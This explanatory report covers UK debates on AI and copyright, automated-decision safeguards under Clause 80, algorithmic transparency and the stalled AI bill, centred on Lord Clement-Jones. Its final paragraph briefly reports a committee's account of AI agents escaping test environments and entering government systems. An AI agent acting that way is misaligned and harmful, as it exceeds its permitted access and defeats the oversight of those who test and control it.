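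The third and fourth arguments are the strongest, and ministers later accepted much of them. In their 2026 report, they concede that existing technical tools do not meet all rights holders' needs, and that adoption and compliance are still problems. The argument about licensing is sound for large publishers but less so for individual writers and musicians, who have little bargaining power. Ministers have since promised a working group on how to help smaller creative organisations license their work.

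British law may be clear about copying in Britain, but much AI training happens abroad. Camrose pointed out that owners often cannot tell whether a model was trained on their work or in which country the copying took place. He suggested a digital watermark that would make copying traceable. Clement-Jones wanted British rules to cover any developer that sold its product in Britain, wherever it had trained the model. Such rules would be hard to enforce against foreign companies, and some might keep their products out of the country.

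### The Kidron copyright amendments

Kidron tried to put much of this into the data bill. Her amendments would have required developers to disclose which works they had used, and given copyright owners a way to contest that use and seek payment. Disclosure would have been useful under any of the four options. If the law stayed the same, owners could use the information to negotiate or sue. Under an opt-out, they could check whether developers had respected their choice.

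Clement-Jones told the House on 28 January that his party supported the amendments "100%", and the Lords adopted them that day. Camrose was sympathetic but wanted the consultation to finish first, which Clement-Jones said baffled him. MPs later removed the amendments.

On 12 May 2025 the Lords voted by 272 to 125 to put a transparency requirement back into the Data Bill. Computing's *Lords Data Bill amendment challenge to government AI plans* quotes Kidron's complaint that creators were expected to "build AI for free with our work" and then rent it back. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued against the requirement in Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*. She said developers would have to disclose every individual work they used at every stage, from first training to the documents a finished model looks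 up, and that this would restrict access to data in a bill meant to widen it. Technology companies accepted some transparency but wanted it general and led by industry.

Ministers argued that copyright did not belong in this bill. On 22 May, Peter Kyle asked MPs to reject a further version, Amendment 49D, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). The two Houses eventually compromised. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), ministers agreed to publish, by 18 March 2026, an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The Act put duties on ministers but none on AI companies, and it did not create a text and data mining exception.

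### Where copyright policy stands

In May 2025, Kyle said that the opt-out was no longer his preferred option. The March 2026 report made the change official. Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary by then, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

Only 3% of respondents to the consultation supported the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). That figure overstates how one-sided opinion was, because most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of rights holders and many followed template letters. Some in the AI and research sectors also objected to the proposal, because they thought it more restrictive than other countries' rules and doubted that it would make Britain competitive. Ministers admitted that they did not know whether reform would attract much investment.

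Clement-Jones and the many others who campaigned against the opt-out have succeeded, at least for now, but they have not won the transparency law. Ministers chose to work with industry on best practice and not to intervene in the licensing market. Ministers are also continuing with a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for licensing digitised cultural works that resembles Clifford's recommendation 13. Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* reports that Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords communications committee, welcomed the retreat on the opt-out but said that "only a mandatory framework" would make developers responsible about training data.

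A disclosure duty is still possible. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition for one, *Protect creators' rights*, and the government replied in August 2026 that its review of how creators can control their work online would inform the decision.

That reply came from the new business and science department. In October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to a culture minister to ask who was now in charge of AI and copyright. In the letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked when ministers would publish the review, and when they would open the consultation they had planned for the summer on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness).

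## Safeguards, regulation and public trust

Clement-Jones was also concerned about people who are affected by AI's decisions but neither build it nor own the material it is trained on. Two of his questions on 16 January, about risks "beyond just safety" and about automated decisions in the data bill, were on their behalf. He did not list the risks he meant, but in later speeches he named bias, invasion of privacy, job losses and unclear liability.

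Lord Vallance replied that ministers would place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). Expert regulators would deal with "the vast majority of AI" at the point of use, so the financial regulators would oversee a bank's AI and the medicines regulator would oversee a diagnostic tool.

This approach depends on the strength of the laws those regulators enforce. When the Lords first debated the data bill in November 2024, Clement-Jones cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had pointed out that safeguards on automated decisions exist only in data protection law (Parallel Parliament). If ministers weakened that law, no other regulator would have an equivalent rule to enforce.

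Lord Clement-Jones made the broader case for safeguards on 21 January 2025, when he supported a Kidron amendment that would have required traders to disclose inferred data, the guesses that companies use AI to make about their customers. As recorded in Parallel Parliament's *42 Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, he warned of "junk inferences", discrimination and predatory targeting, and recalled Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that built psychological profiles of voters. Without safeguards, he said, the public might lose trust and there could be "a backlash against the use of AI", which would hinder the government's ambitions. Cambridge Analytica is good evidence that misuse of data causes outrage, but weaker evidence that people then stop using the technology.

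He also regretted that the data bill was not progressing "in tandem with an AI Bill". Viscount Camrose agreed, but opposed the amendment. Camrose said the cost of compliance would grow with the size of the models, and doubted that he would want to receive a company's guesses about him.

### Automated decisions and Clause 80

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, used to give people a right not to have software alone make significant decisions about them, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect, such as the refusal of a loan. Organisations could automate such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, another law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented.

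Clause 80 of the data bill replaced this rule with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They keep tight restrictions on the use of sensitive data, such as health records, race and religion. Organisations may automate significant decisions using other data if they tell the person, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. A lender no longer has to find an exception to let software reject applicants, and it is up to those applicants to object.

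In the main debate on the clause on 21 January, Clement-Jones said the change made individuals responsible for enforcing their rights, when companies should have to show why automation was permissible (Parallel Parliament (2025)). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has since described the change in similar but more neutral terms, quoted by Inside Privacy, as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

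The new safeguards cover every significant decision that software makes alone, so Lord Clement-Jones overstated the problem when he said that protection would apply only to decisions made with sensitive data. His underlying worry was that postcode, nationality and sex do not count as sensitive data, although decisions based on them can easily discriminate.

In November 2024, Lord Clement-Jones cited three policing tools that he said had discriminatory effects: HART, which predicted reoffending; PredPol, which used postcodes to decide where to send officers; and the gangs matrix, a collection of intelligence on suspected gang members. But officers usually make the final decision when using tools like these, so a rule about solely automated decisions may not apply to them.

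His Amendment 28 addressed that gap by extending the safeguards to decisions that were "predominantly" automated. Vallance answered that such decisions already meaningfully involved a person, and that a vaguer test might deter organisations from using helpful systems. Camrose also preferred a clear line, saying that a decision either had meaningful human involvement or did not, and that words like "predominantly" would bring in "analogue concepts". Clement-Jones said he would wear the accusation as "a badge of pride".

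A rule that depends on "meaningful human involvement" is only useful if people know what the phrase covers. An official who approves hundreds of software recommendations a day without reading them is hardly involved in a meaningful way. Clement-Jones's Amendment 36 would have given ministers six months to work with the ICO on a definition, or explain why none was needed. Camrose was more sympathetic to this amendment because his own argument relied so heavily on the phrase.

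Vallance said the answer depended on context. He pointed to ICO guidance under which a reviewer must actively consider the decision and be free to change it before it takes effect. Ministers could also define the term later through regulations. This power was one of Clement-Jones's concerns, because he did not want the Secretary of State alone to control the definition. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher who had signed the amendment, feared that ministers might weaken the definition.

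### Public records of algorithms

Clement-Jones also wanted public bodies to publish details of the automated systems they used, including their purpose, their data and the steps taken to reduce risks. Government departments already had to publish such records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but only as a matter of government policy. His Amendment 34 would have created a legal duty to do so. He was pursuing similar aims through a private member's bill on automated decisions in the public sector, which was due for debate on 13 December 2024. Such bills seldom become law without government support.

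Baroness Freeman, a crossbencher who had worked on algorithms that help people make decisions, provided the best evidence for a legal duty. She had read the records departments published that December. The record for a tool that finds exporters named the methods used to test it but gave no results, and linked to a web page that the public could not open. The record for an object detection trial in Cambridgeshire gave only the supplier's figure, an average precision of 43.5% in a test environment. She wanted public bodies to publish how well each system worked in real use and to update the figures every year.

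Vallance conceded that the records were "not yet in the state in which we would wish them to be". He said a new government service would test models before release. When Freeman asked whether the results would be public, Vallance said he expected ministers to publish as much as they could. Camrose thought the standard would adapt better without a law.

### The promised code of practice

Clement-Jones had also tabled a probing amendment to delete Clause 80, meant to get assurances from the minister. In response, Vallance promised that ministers would require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as "an early priority" once the bill became law. Clement-Jones called the clause "probably the weakest link in the Bill" but withdrew his amendment, and he did not put the others to a vote. The government and the Conservatives both opposed Amendment 28, so he would probably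 have lost a vote on it.

Clement-Jones was unenthusiastic about the alternative the Conservatives offered that evening, Camrose's amendment to add five principles for AI, including fairness and accountability, to the data bill. He supported the principles and hoped they would open a future AI bill, but he thought they overlapped with existing data law and would produce "a very confused regulator". The House rejected the amendment by 112 votes to 79.

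Clause 80 became law largely as ministers wanted. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Travers Smith, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*) and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). They cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement, so the final law does not include the "predominantly" test. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March, along with a report on automated decisions in recruitment.

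The code has taken longer. Regulations requiring the ICO to write it came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The code must cover AI development and use as well as automated decisions, and include guidance on children's data. Burges Salmon (2026) expected the ICO to publish it later in the year. But in October the ICO was still asking for evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, with a deadline of 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). It asked about security, record-keeping and which company is legally responsible for the data an agent uses.

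Organisations have therefore had the looser rules since February, but not the finished code that Vallance promised when Clement-Jones withdrew his amendment. They can use the ICO's guidance in the meantime, but a statutory code carries more weight because courts and the regulator must take it into account where relevant.

### Whether regulation speeds up adoption

In May and June 2025 Clement-Jones turned his warning about a backlash into a general argument for regulation. He made it in a speech that the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) published in extracts, and again in the New Statesman. Many organisations are hesitating to use AI, he said, because they are unsure about liability, ethical boundaries and public acceptance, not because of the technology's limits. Clear rules, he argued, would settle those doubts and so speed up the spread of AI, contrary to the usual view that regulation holds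 innovation back.

He cited no survey of hesitant organisations, though figures on public opinion give him some support. The Bishop of Oxford told the Lords in February 2025 that, in the government's survey, 43% of people trusted that AI's impact would be positive and 33% believed it would be negative (Parallel Parliament (2025)). A third of the public is a large group for a hospital or council to win over. But the survey measured public expectations of AI, and organisations may hold back for other reasons, such as cost or a lack of trained staff.

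His point about liability has better support. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. This gives a cautious manager a good reason to wait, though it is not evidence of how many are waiting.

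His claim that clear rules would help gets some backing from people who disagreed with him about the rules. Camrose complained that uncertainty over the promised AI bill was "creating real challenges for AI labs and their customers". The UK government had said that targeted legislation would support growth by ending uncertainty and strengthening public trust. However, ministers could also have ended the uncertainty by announcing that there would be no bill. That would have pleased some developers, but hospitals would still not have known who pays when an AI system harms a patient.

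New laws can also create doubts. Camrose told the Lords that on 3 July 2025 more than 150 large European businesses had asked the European Commission to pause the EU's AI Act, which they considered rigid and complex (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Clement-Jones would probably reply that he wanted a different kind of law. In CXOTalk's *AI, Digital Assets, and Public Trust*, he asks for "clarity, consistency, and certainty", with rules proportionate to the risk and common international standards.

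In the New Statesman, Lord Clement-Jones preferred broad principles to prescriptive rules. Such principles are hard to combine with the legal certainty he also wanted, because they leave companies to work out what the principles mean in practice. The same problem had arisen in the debate on Clause 80, where he complained that undefined terms created legal uncertainty, while Vallance defended them as flexible.

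Clement-Jones relied mostly on assertion and analogy for the final step of his argument, that clear rules lead to faster adoption. He told the Taylor Wessing audience that there was "good evidence" that regulation could stimulate innovation, but the published extracts contain no example. His article *AI regulation does not stifle innovation* compared AI rules with the environmental regulations that had "spurred cleaner technologies". The comparison supports the narrower claim that rules can change what companies invent. It does not show that more people would use AI, or that regulation is painless, since environmental rules also imposed costs on polluters.

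Baroness Harding, a Conservative, had come closer to offering direct evidence in January. She said that an earlier code on designing online services for children had "driven real change", because technology companies never get round to safety features unless someone requires them. Her example suggests that a code can make products safer, but Clement-Jones's argument still needs evidence that safer products then spread faster.

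### The case against broader rules

Camrose objected mainly because he thought AI could generate billions of pounds for the economy and did not want to make it "more administratively burdensome" for business. His five principles show that he accepted some rules, but he wanted them to be flexible. He said that detailed regulation of today's language models might soon look like regulation of Betamax videocassettes.

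Lord Ranger, a vice-chair of the all-party group on AI that Clement-Jones co-founded, told the Lords in February 2025 that many smaller companies felt the talk of regulation and safety "drowns out their success stories". He was complaining about a lack of attention more than about any particular rule, and he gave no figures. Vallance said he "could not agree more".

Vallance argued that most of the necessary regulation already existed. When Lord Patel asked which areas lacked it, Vallance named only the control of frontier models. A single AI law might duplicate or contradict the rules that specialist regulators already apply.

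Lord Holmes, a Conservative who has campaigned with Clement-Jones for AI legislation, gave an example that is awkward for Clement-Jones: a jobseeker who is repeatedly left off shortlists and does not know that AI is involved. Holmes has pointed out that recruitment has no regulator of its own. The ICO can act on the use of personal data in hiring, and its March 2026 report suggests it intends to, but the applicant must first find out that software made the decision.

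Some newer figures suggest that regulation can delay access to AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation. The higher EU figure fits that explanation, but Britain has no AI act, so other rules or commercial choices must account for its 7%.

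### The AI bill that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers then said they would "shortly" consult on it. In April 2025 Vallance told Camrose, on behalf of the government, that the planned bill would cover artificial general intelligence and other cutting-edge systems and leave everyday uses of AI to existing regulators. Even if ministers had delivered the bill on time, it would have done little about the risks "beyond just safety" that Clement-Jones had raised.

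In January 2026, Lord Clement-Jones pressed ministers on the delay in a debate on superintelligent AI (systems that would surpass human abilities), saying that 18 months had passed without a consultation or draft bill. He asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they "cannot get round even to publishing a consultation" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*). He declared an interest as a consultant on AI regulation to the law firm DLA Piper. Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators were already acting and that ministers did not speculate about future legislation. She promised to keep peers informed "should and when" a consultation came, a less definite commitment than the earlier "shortly".

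Andy Burnham's government raised the status of AI in July 2026 by giving Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a place at cabinet meetings, but it did not revive the bill. Narayan said that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary infrastructure and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said this was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Burnham promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to work towards a global code on AI.

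Two parliamentary committees asked for much more that autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It described the current law as "patchy and confused", and gave examples such as prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities. The committee reached these conclusions through its own inquiry, which received more than 70 written submissions, but they concern the kinds of harm that Clement-Jones had raised over Clause 80.

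In October ministers proposed new powers less directly, through a late addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refused. It could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre relied on the developer's model. Smith objected that Parliament would have about one day to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on foreign models and cannot risk deterring their developers. The powers are aimed at security and would do little for someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm.

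The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee argued that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it, and that recent incidents, in which AI agents escaped test environments and entered government systems, had damaged that trust. It identified ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of any duty to report incidents or power to halt a release. It also found that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, still relied on developers to give it access voluntarily.
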